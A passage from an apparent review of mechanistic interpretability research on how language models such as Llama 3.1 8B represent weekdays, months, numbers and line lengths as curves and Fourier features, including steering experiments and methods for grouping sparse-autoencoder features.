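Some of the answers were too high by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14. If these count as correct, the swap produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, and it never made the model name a month. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions. Fourier features would also explain the extra 100, since 14 and 114 have the same angle at periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

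The same swap helps explain the model's mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B fails on "twenty months after October", for example, but the activation still contains the right sum, 30. Among the month questions the model answered wrongly, 63% of swaps revealed the correct sum. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

#### Steering the sum

If a model stores the sum in Fourier features, changing their angles should change the month it answers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these features only on ordinary addition, then used them to steer the model on calendar tasks. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so setting the angles to those of 6 should change the answer from July to June.

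For each period T, they measured the activation's distance r from the centre of the circle and moved it to

$$\alpha r\,\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\Big),$$

where n′ is the new sum and α sets the strength. This moved the answers towards the intended ones in all the tasks, so the features influence calendar arithmetic even though the probes never saw a calendar question during training. But α had to be 10, which made the circles ten times their natural size. The need for such a large change suggests, as Feucht and colleagues acknowledge, that these features alone may not fully determine what later layers do.

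#### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues also identified the neurons that write the sum by searching the MLP of layer 18 for neurons whose output lay largely in the directions that hold the answer. For ordinary addition they found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Of these, 16 also met this criterion for months and 15 for weekdays. No neuron outside the 28 met it for either task.

Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero instead reduced it only to 86%. Most of that smaller drop came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the 28 don't include some neurons with long periods.

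The neurons fall into separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron is active at regular intervals as the sum increases, and it writes to the Fourier feature with the same period. One neuron with period 10 responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum's angle.

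In Llama's MLPs, a neuron's strength is a product of two weighted sums of the activation h:

$$\text{strength} = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\times(u\cdot h),$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one weighted sum to read the starting month, day or hour and the other to read the number to add. The neuron then multiplies them, which is the operation the Clock's identities require.

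These groups make a pure bag of heuristics a less convincing description of layer 18. Each neuron follows a simple rule of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe, but neurons with the same period jointly produce an angle. The short periods help the model tell neighbouring months apart. When Feucht and colleagues set only the two neurons with period 2 to zero, the model could no longer separate odd sums from even ones as clearly, so probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours.

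### Where the calendar circle fits in

The two sets of interventions are compatible because they involve different parts of the calculation. Engels and colleagues changed the day or month at its own token in the early layers, where the circle identifies it. Feucht and colleagues studied the final token around layer 18, after the model has copied the month there. The model uses base-10 Fourier features to add the month's number, then converts the sum. A circle for the answer appears in later layers.

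Llama 3.1 8B uses its circle of months, in that changing the circle alters the answer, but it does not add months by rotating that circle. Instead, it adds angles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which it also uses for ordinary sums. To do this, the model has to convert August to 8. Gould and colleagues found signs of a similar link between months and numbers in Pythia-1.4B, where a probe trained on numbers gave the right position for most months.

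To rotate the weekday circle, a model would also need to represent the number of days as an angle with period 7. Fu and colleagues could not read remainders after division by 7 from Llama 3 8B's representations of numbers. For a model that already adds ordinary numbers well, converting the sum to a position in the cycle may therefore be easier than learning a separate rotation for every cycle.

This explanation may not hold for Mistral 7B, which Feucht and colleagues did not study. Mistral has no single token for 14, so it may handle the intermediate sum differently. They also did not work out how Llama converts 14 to February, or test questions that require counting backwards.

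### Counting characters to the end of a line

Attention heads can compute with the shape of a curve more directly when a task requires a comparison. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model whose weights are not public. In text wrapped to a fixed width, the model has to predict when the next word no longer fits. Its tokens don't include their length, so it must learn how many characters each has, keep a running count and compare that count with the width of earlier lines.

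Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations in layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components explained 95% of their variance. Removing these six dimensions substantially raised the model's loss only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the real count with the one for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

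The model stores the width of earlier lines on a second curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. Certain attention heads compare this width with the count for the current line. An attention head multiplies the activations at the current token and an earlier token by learned matrices, and the dot product of the results determines how much it reads from the earlier token. In these heads, the matrices rotate one curve so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly greater than i, so the head attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

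A simplified version with a single circle shows why a curve helps. If the count i and the width k are angles on that circle, and the head rotates the count by an offset ε, the dot product is

$$\cos\big(\omega(i + \varepsilon - k)\big).$$

The head's score depends only on the difference between the two numbers, i and k, and is largest when the line has ε characters left. If the model stored i and k as positions on a line instead, the score would be a multiple of their product, which grows as they grow and does not peak where they are close.

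A circle that covers 150 characters in one turn would give a very broad peak, since each character takes up only 2.4 degrees. The real curve bends through more dimensions, which separates neighbouring counts better. The model also uses several of these heads with different offsets. A single head gives nearly the same output for 5 remaining characters as for 17, but the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the values in the range.

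The model then compares the space left on the line with the length of the word it is likely to write next. Near the end of the network, it represents these two quantities in almost perpendicular directions, so one flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary that Gurnee and colleagues derived from the average activations scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

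In the line-break task, both numbers are already character counts, and the model needs only their difference. A question about months combines a month with an ordinary number, and the answer must be a month. This may be why rotating one curve against another works well for line breaks, while Llama 3.1 8B uses base 10 as an intermediate step for months.

### Training a model on the shape

If these accounts are right, making the shapes more regular should improve the answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They trained a LoRA, a small set of additional weights, to move activations towards an ideal shape, without penalising wrong answers. For comparison, they trained another LoRA in the usual way, on the answers alone.

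For month questions, the ideal shape was a set of circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 at the final token in layer 18. The training moved the average activation for each starting month, and for each number to add, towards its correct position on every circle. This required labels for the two inputs, but not for the answer. Both LoRAs were trained only on questions with sums up to 24, while the test included sums up to 96.

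For line breaks, Todd and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B also represents the character count on a helix in layer 5. They then trained the model to make this helix more regular. The error in the table is the average distance, in characters, between the model's line break and the correct one.

| Training | Months correct | Line-break error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 13.5 characters |
| On the answers | 71.9% | 4.6 characters |
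| On the shape | 73.3% | 7.3 characters |

For months, the shape was as useful for training as the answers were. For line breaks, it was less useful, mainly when the model had seen only a few earlier lines. With five or more earlier lines, the two LoRAs differed by only about 0.4 characters.

The LoRA trained on answers also supports the base-10 account. Its training did not specify which periods to use, but it made the base-10 circles in layer 18 clearer and had little effect on circles with other periods. This evidence is not fully independent, because eight of the twelve people who wrote the paper on base-10 addition also worked on this one.

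Todd and colleagues patched the improved circles from the trained models into the original one, but accuracy on months rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching in the improved helix reduced the line-break error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Replacing the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most on months recovered most of the improvement. Training on the shape had therefore changed something outside it, which accounts for most of the better answers.

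## Whether the space between Monday and Tuesday means anything

Seven points on a circle could be seven separate states that happen to lie in calendar order, or seven samples of a quantity that varies smoothly, such as time. A plot can't show which, because researchers add the curve between the points. The difference matters for steering. If the circle is continuous, moving an activation halfway from Monday to Tuesday gives the model an intermediate value, perhaps Monday night. If it isn't, the result may be a vector that no text would produce.

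*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) argues that words form a finite set of separate points, so a smooth path between two token embeddings has no clear meaning. But *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) claims that interpolated embeddings are meaningful to models even when they match no well-defined concept. Neither argument settles the case of weekdays, because after the first attention step the vector at "Monday" also depends on the words before it, so "Late on Monday" could move it towards Tuesday. The circle is continuous only if some texts produce activations between the days and later layers use them as intermediate values.

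### Evidence for a continuous circle

Engels and colleagues saw nothing between neighbouring days in the circles they found with SAEs. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the activations at layer 30 onto the plane of the weekday circle. "Very early" moved the activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. But they only plotted these shifts, which doesn't show that the model uses them as information about time.

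In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a spline (a smooth curve) through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for the seven answers. To steer the model, they replaced the activation with 50 successive points from one day to another, either along the first curve or along a straight line.

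Probability passed steadily from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. On an ideal circle, the line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, where no day stands out.

The table compares the two routes on four tasks. The correlations are between distances in the activations and distances along the curve of output probabilities. The deviation measures how far the steered outputs were from that curve, so lower is better.

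| Task | Correlation, curve | Correlation, straight | Deviation, curve | Deviation, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the second curve. For weekdays, these activations matched the first curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42.

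These results favour steering along the curve, but they are weak evidence that the points between the days mean anything. The spline visits the days in calendar order because the researchers fitted it that way. The change between days should also be smooth this close to the output, where few layers remain and the logits are weighted sums of their output. An activation between "Monday" and "Tuesday" then gives a mixture of the two probabilities, and a curve through seven unrelated words would presumably do the same. Goodfire's *Manifold steering*, a plain-language account of the work, describes the outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle, so the second curve has the same gaps as the first.

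### Activation plateaus

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim steered much earlier in the network and measured how sensitive the model was at each point. Their method relies on activation plateaus, regions where moving an activation hardly changes the output.

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) studied these regions in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved an early activation from its value on one text to its value on the other. For some pairs, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Each further layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the jump. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers held the MLP outputs constant, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect.

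Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found no plateaus in untrained models, and sharper ones in larger models and after more training. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output jumped when the last word changed from "very" to "in", but changed almost steadily from "mist" to "dust". Similar words such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" therefore may not have separate plateaus.

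To measure sensitivity, researchers use the Jacobian J, a table of how much each number in a later activation y changes when each number in an earlier activation x changes slightly. Its size is

$$\lVert J\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2}.$$

A low value means that small changes in any direction have little effect. Gupta and colleagues treat a low value as a sign that the model produces such activations naturally.

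They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and a spline through the average activation for each day. If a is the original activation at the day's token, c the average for that day and σ(u) a point on the spline, the steered activation is

$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c.$$

Moving u around the circle at a constant speed in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B changed the output in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. The sensitivity at layer 2 had seven minima, one at each day. These minima extended inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

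The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, for three models.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the space of the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

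A step along the circle between two days should affect the output more than a step near one day, because it changes which day the activation resembles most. This makes the large values in the first row less informative about whether activations between days are unnatural. The last row is a better test, where the difference is 12% in Llama, 30% in Mistral and almost nothing in GPT-2 XL.

The steps might also arise because the model can only name whole days. To guard against this, Gupta and colleagues used sentences in which the next word was unlikely to be the name of a day, with a total probability of about 2%. When they removed the names of the days from the output, the changes became smaller but the seven peaks remained.

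They also repeated the test on the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the day in the question at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering the answer at layer 28 produced a smooth change. The results of the two experiments are therefore compatible, because one changed a day the model had read and the other changed a day it was about to name.

### Time of day, uncertainty and ordinary text

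Time of day is the most obvious meaning the space between days could have. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and found that it represents the hour almost entirely outside the plane of the weekdays. The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to that plane.

Early hours moved a day slightly towards the previous one, and late hours towards the next, as in Mistral 7B. But the shift never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If time were spaced evenly around the circle, midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

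The researchers then tested whether the model uses the shift. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation at "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day. If the circle were a continuous weekly clock, this would change the time by twelve hours, but the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02, or about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance along a "late–early" direction off the circle made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model has a direction for time of day that is separate from the circle. They report this test only for Llama 3.1 8B, so the result could differ for Mistral 7B.

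A point between two days could instead mean that the model is unsure which one applies. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and read the activation at the full stop. As the two days became more equally likely, the activation moved towards the centre instead of around the circle. At an even split, its distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller, while its angle from the nearest day hardly changed. The activations for individual sentences fell into two groups, one near each day, so averaging them would have created a false point in between. For neighbouring days, the groups were too close to separate clearly, so the evidence comes mainly from days two or three apart and is weakest for pairs such as Monday and Tuesday.

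In ordinary text, the activations for weekdays form seven distinct clusters once the effect of the preceding words is removed. In nearly 50,000 web excerpts that ended in a weekday, the activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, which seemed to fill the gaps between neighbouring days, only 0.90 apart. To separate the effect of the preceding words from that of the day, Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23. Context had moved all seven days together rather than rotating them around the circle.

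### How much low sensitivity proves

The results on time of day, uncertainty and ordinary text are all evidence against a continuous weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B, and none of them relies on plateaus. The sensitivity results are harder to interpret because nobody has established what causes plateaus.

One proposed cause is error correction, in which a network suppresses the interference between features that share dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for signs of this in six models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. They pushed early activations along mixtures of two directions until the plateau ended. If s₁ and s₂ are the two parts of the push, each divided by the push that would be needed in that direction alone, the edge of the plateau follows

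$$s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} = 1.$$

With p = 2, only the total size of the push matters. The measured p was about 2.3 for directions that represent concepts such as gender, and about 2 for random directions. An even mixture of two concept directions therefore has to be about 5% larger than a push along one of them to have the same effect, which is a small but real difference.

They found these plateaus around activations from ordinary web text, not only around words from a fixed list. Any model that responds similarly to similar texts should be insensitive to small changes near activations it often produces, so low sensitivity may indicate which activations are natural. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports this, reporting that activations assembled from SAE features lacked the plateaus of real ones. But the measure may miss some natural activations,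 and all this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers, with Heimersheim an author each time.

Sensitivity could also rise between the days because the spline is wrong. Even if the days lay on a continuous curve, a spline fitted through seven averages could leave that curve between the averages. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and add that it would also be a problem for anyone who steers along such a spline.

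### Numbers, years and other quantities

Weekdays are a poor test of continuity in general, because text rarely needs a value between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing colour next. Some evidence comes from models that also process images. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) changed images gradually from yellow through orange to red and found representations consistent with a continuous change. But the images themselves varied continuously, unlike colour words.

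A quantity the model has to estimate may also behave differently. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how language models represent the mean of a distribution of numbers, using means from 300 to 700. Steering along a fitted curve kept the predictions much closer to the intended distribution than steering in a straight line did. Intermediate means are real values, but this result again shows only that steering along the curve works better than steering along the line.

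*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) found that models represent written numbers with extra gaps where the number of digits changes. It compared average activations in six models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. In every layer of the main analysis, a logarithmic scale with an extra gap between 9 and 10 fitted better than a purely continuous one, and the same was true for a gap between 99 and 100. There was no comparable gap at 15 or 150, or between cold and hot temperatures. Llama 3 8B had the gap at 10 even though 9 and 10 are each a single token in that model. A test of continuity should therefore avoid these boundaries, because a change in the number of digits could be mistaken for a discrete state.

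Years allow a test that weekdays do not, because real years lie between the ones used to fit the spline. Researchers could fit it through 1900, 1910, 1920 and so on, then steer an early layer's activation to the position the spline predicts for 1905. If the model represents years continuously at that scale, the real activation for 1905 should be near that position, and the model should answer questions as if 1905 were in the text. Sensitivity along the spline should also not dip at particular years. Dips only at the years used for fitting would suggest an artefact of the spline, while dips at every year would suggest that the model represents years as separate states.

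GPT-J has passed part of this test for numbers, because the curves Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted also worked for numbers they had left out of the fit. This shows that the model arranges whole numbers by a rule, but not that a point between 36 and 37 means 36.5.

To test that, researchers could steer to the halfway point between 36 and 37 and ask whether the number is larger than 36.4 and whether it is larger than 36.6. A continuous representation should give "yes" and then "no". If the model treats the point as 36 or 37, it will get one of the two wrong. Because the questions have yes-or-no answers, the model does not have to choose between 36 and 37 in its output. It would first have to pass the same test with 36.5 written out. An equivalent test for calendar years would use phrases such as "early 1936" and "late 1936", with unrelated phrases as controls.

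*MAxBench* (2026) samples points along a fitted shape, including points between the averages, and tests whether steering to them produces valid instances of the concept and covers its full range. A model with seven separate weekday states could pass this test, because a point between Monday and Tuesday could produce either day. Valid outputs alone would therefore not show that the space between the two days means anything.

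Fourier features could make the result for numbers mixed. Moving from 36 to 36.5 turns the circle with period 100 by 1.8 degrees, half the step between whole numbers. But the cosine with period 2 is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so at 36.5 it is 0, a value it never has for a whole number. A model could represent size continuously while treating odd and even as separate states, so the test should move the long-period and short-period components separately as well as together.

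## Reading single-token features in groups

People browsing a dictionary of SAE features see one feature at a time, with a label such as "Tuesday", so they don't see these curves. The label usually comes from a language model, which reads texts that strongly activate the feature and describes what they have in common. Zhang and colleagues point out that the label therefore describes a set of inputs rather than a direction.

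### What a correct label leaves out

Zhang and colleagues show that looking for the features that represent a concept and looking for the concept that describes a feature can give different results. In the largest SAE of the calendar study of GPT-2 small, the Tuesday feature corresponds to one word, but three general weekday features are also active on "Tuesday". Deleting the Tuesday feature therefore leaves those three in place.

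The label can also be too narrow. Suppose a feature measures how far an activation points towards Tuesday on an ideal weekday circle, with no threshold. It will be at full strength on Tuesday, 62% on Monday and Wednesday, and zero on the other days. If the examples are equally intense, the twenty strongest will all contain "Tuesday", as they would for a feature that is active on Tuesday alone, so only weaker examples can distinguish the two features.

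Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, where temperatures lie along a curve. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end, and a feature labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" is active at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither mentions a temperature scale or the other feature.

Automatic scoring doesn't catch such omissions. In one common test, called fuzzing, a language model receives the label and some texts with marked words, and judges whether the marks match the feature's activity. The label "Tuesday" can get a perfect score whether or not the feature belongs to a circle.

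### Steering with one feature

When a model represents weekdays on a circle, adding the direction of a feature labelled "Tuesday" can fail to make the model treat another day as Tuesday. If each day's activation is a shared weekday part plus a position on the circle, and the Tuesday feature has the same two parts, then adding the feature at its natural strength to Friday's activation doubles the shared part. The two positions on the circle are 154 degrees apart, so they mostly cancel, and their sum points midway between Wednesday and Thursday at 0.45 of the circle's normal radius.

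Subtracting Friday's vector and adding Tuesday's gives exactly the right point, but this requires knowing that the two belong together. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this kind of geometry explains why steering with single features is often unreliable. They did not test this explanation directly, because their steering experiments moved activations between the averages for neighbouring values.

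### Comparing two training runs

A feature's number and label apply only to the SAE it came from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than SAEs with an L1 penalty did.

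Bhalla and colleagues point out that tiling could cause some of this disagreement, but it should cause little on a circle with many tiles. If one SAE has seven evenly spaced directions and another has the same seven rotated by half a step, each direction has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with its nearest counterpart. With three directions, the similarity can fall to 0.50. Calendar circles divided into single days or months should therefore match fairly well between runs. Most of the missing 70% probably has other causes, such as shapes with more dimensions or rare features that only one run learned.

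### Finding the rest of the group

Zhang and colleagues combine features by taking the inputs that activate all of them. This can make a broad feature more specific, but it cannot recover the days of the week as a group from seven single-day features, because no token activates all seven.

Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles using cosine similarity between decoder directions, which ignores when features are active. Other measures compare features only by their activity. Conditional co-activation is the share of one feature's active tokens on which a second feature is also active. Correlation measures whether the two features' activations rise and fall together. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between how often both are active together and how often chance predicts they would be.

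Bhalla and colleagues add a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is active on a token and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how features i and j are related after allowing for all the others. A positive coupling means they tend to be active together, a negative one means they tend to exclude each other, and zero means they are independent once the rest are known. For example, a feature for Tuesday and one for meeting times might be positively correlated only because both accompany a general weekday feature, in which case their coupling could be zero.

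For just two features, the coupling has a simple formula,

$$J = \frac14 \log\frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}},$$

where n₁₁ counts the tokens on which both are active, n₀₀ those on which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ those on which only one is. The table applies the activity measures to two features that are each active on 100 of 10,000 tokens. For simplicity, it calculates the correlation from whether the features are active, while Bhalla and colleagues used their strengths.

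| Measure | Together on 90 tokens | Together on 1 token | Never together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-activation | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.90 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 4.50 | 0 | −∞ |
| Ising coupling | 2.27 | 0 | −∞ |

All four measures detect features that occur together. Exclusion is harder to detect because two features this rare would coincide only once by chance, so the infinite values in the last column depend on a single missing token. Bhalla and colleagues keep the values finite by penalising large couplings when they fit the model. They then look for groups with strong couplings of either sign, since both shattering and capture produce them.

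Each position in the text holds only one token, so a feature for "Tuesday" excludes one for "Wednesday" and also one for an unrelated word such as "carburettor". A negative coupling between two single-token features is therefore no evidence that they share a curve. The general weekday features are more useful for grouping, because each is active together with each of the seven single-day features and can link them.

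### How strong is the case against cosine similarity?

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on Llama 3.1 8B, using features for colours, weekdays and temperatures. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity and correlation did not separate them.

The test was small, with three features per concept, so only nine of the 36 pairs came from the same group. Their method of choosing features may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. In their other experiments, they picked the direction that explained the most variance, removed its contribution, then picked the next. This favours directions that differ from those already chosen. On an ideal seven-day circle, it would pick Monday and then a day two steps away, such as Wednesday, whose similarity to Monday is −0.22. It could miss Tuesday, which would link the two because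 its similarity to each is 0.62.

Engels and colleagues clustered the whole dictionary, including those connecting features. Their success with weekdays and months in two models shows that cosine similarity can work when many closely spaced features cover a circle. It should fail when only a few features span the circle, for example when four features represent the two ends of each axis. Any two of these features are at right angles or opposite, so no pair has a positive similarity.

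The Ising method also worked on the whole dictionary of a BatchTopK SAE. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one that nobody had looked for, about measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues do not report recovering a group for the weekdays. They regard grouping features after training as an unreliable workaround, because features that respond to several unrelated things blur the groups. For a token-level feature, it seems sensible to collect candidates using both cosine similarity and co-activation, then check the shape they form.

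### Dictionaries that store planes

An alternative is to train the dictionary in groups from the start. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose an SAE called SASA whose basic unit is a small set of directions. For group k, the encoder Eₖ computes r coordinates from the activation x. The SASA keeps only the s groups whose coordinates have the greatest total length and adds up their contributions:

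$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{top } s} D_k E_k x.$$

The sparsity limit applies to groups, so an active group counts once whether it uses one coordinate or two. Coordinates can also be negative, which lets two of them cover a whole circle. A separate penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions within a group. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, in an idealised case with only one feature, spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution puts the whole feature in one group. The proof does not cover activations that contain several features.

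SASA was trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 small with 4,096 groups of six directions, and compared with three types of ordinary SAE that had the same total number of directions. The tests used ten families of words, including weekdays and months. The table shows the best ordinary SAE on each measure.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the family member, up to 6 directions | 68.9% | 86.2% |
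| Identifying the family member, up to 24 directions | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Average absorption within families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Score for automatic labels | 88.4% | 83.2% |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |

A group that detects weekdays therefore also tends to indicate which day it is, while the few ordinary features that best detect weekdays often do not. This advantage shrinks when the ordinary SAE can use more features. The lower label score is understandable because one description has to fit a whole family.

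Labels for groups can be misleading too. One group in GPT-2 small responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional space. But the five texts that activate it most all contain the name of a weekday, so a label based on them would miss the months, years and seasons.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared how SASA and the SAE of Engels and colleagues represent months in Mistral 7B. Among the units that responded to month names, they found 77 SAE features but only eight SASA groups. In the main SASA group, the averages for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order. Each group has eight directions, making 64 in total, so the reduction from 77 is smaller than the number of groups suggests. SASA's dictionary also had half as many directions as the SAE's. SASA's main benefit is that it groups the directions for months together.

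They also steered Mistral 7B with these groups. Removing the month group's directions at an earlier month name reduced the probability that the model would repeat a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing random directions or those of a control group left it at 84.7% or more. In a separate test, they replaced the earlier month name with an unrelated noun and added the average month vector to the activation at that noun. At twice the vector's normal strength, the probability of a month name rose from 5.6% to 78.7%. These results show that the group influences whether the model names a month. They don't show whether a month's position on the ring determines which month the model names, because the added vector is an average over months.

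Bilinear autoencoders change the function that each feature computes. Thomas Dooms and Ward Gauderis proposed them in 2025 as a way to find manifolds. Where an ordinary SAE feature uses one weighted sum of the activation, a bilinear one multiplies two. Adding two such products can give

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2,$$

which has the same value everywhere on a circle around the origin. A quadratic function can therefore detect that an activation lies on the weekday circle, whatever the day. An ordinary feature can do this only if the days also share a direction outside the circle's plane. The quadratic value does not identify the day, which still has to come from the two coordinates.

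### Starting from labels

Supervised methods need someone to name the values of a concept beforehand. A circular probe needs a label for each example and an assumed position on the circle for each label. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling needs labels and a list of candidate shapes. For each shape, it searches for a linear map that makes distances between activations match distances on the shape. Modell and colleagues measure distances along the curve of years. They need no labels to build the curve, but they need the years and a proposed spacing to interpret it.

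These methods are good at testing a named concept but can't discover an unnamed one, and with few values they can produce a shape from almost nothing. Suppose a linear map with a constant term sends the averages for n values, each with p coordinates, to assigned positions. If the assignments are shuffled at random, the map will still explain an average share of the variance equal to

$$\frac{p}{n-1},$$

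provided the averages vary in all p dimensions and p is less than n. With six coordinates and twelve months, this is 55%. With six coordinates and seven weekdays, it is 100%, so any order of the days gives a perfect circle. Even with five components, the number Engels and colleagues used for their circular probes, it would be 83% for seven averages, which is why their interventions are much stronger evidence than the fit.

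Dalili and Mahdavi fitted their month circle for GPT-2 small by mapping the group's averages towards evenly spaced points in calendar order, so the plot alone doesn't show that the model has such a circle. Their ring in Mistral 7B is better evidence because they drew it without calendar targets.

### Controls for a claim about a group

Token-level features appear even in untrained models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. In many settings, automatic labels for features from the trained and randomized models scored similarly. The gap in scores was wider in the smallest models, so comparing against a randomized copy may be more informative for a model the size of GPT-2 small than for a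 larger one.

A random network can produce a Tuesday feature because it still gives each token a consistent vector. When Heap and colleagues drew a new random vector each time a token appeared, the labels scored close to chance. Features in the randomised models were concentrated on fewer tokens than those in the trained models, and did not become more varied in later layers. A feature active on one token is therefore weak evidence of anything the model learned.

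Order among the features is a better test. If the embeddings are random too, nothing should place Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. Heap and colleagues also randomised models while keeping the trained embeddings, and a circle that still appears in such a model could come entirely from the embeddings. Comparing both versions would show how much of the order the later layers add. Their published measurements cover individual features, so they don't include this comparison.

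SAEs need a similar control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping the encoder or decoder directions fixed at random values, or keeping the decoder directions close to their random starting values. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for labels and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's answers.

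Even success at editing therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE learned meaningful directions. But in a space this large, completely random decoder directions have almost no cosine similarity to one another, typically about 0.02 in Gemma 2 2B. They could not produce the weekday cluster that Engels and colleagues found by cosine similarity, so the cluster's geometry is evidence of meaningful directions, which good label scores cannot provide.

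Testing on held-out contexts guards against mistaking an effect of a few sentence templates for a general shape. Dalili and Mahdavi built their steering vectors from four templates and tested them on twelve others. Holding out a whole day of the week is a stricter test of a claim about order.

### From one feature to a circle

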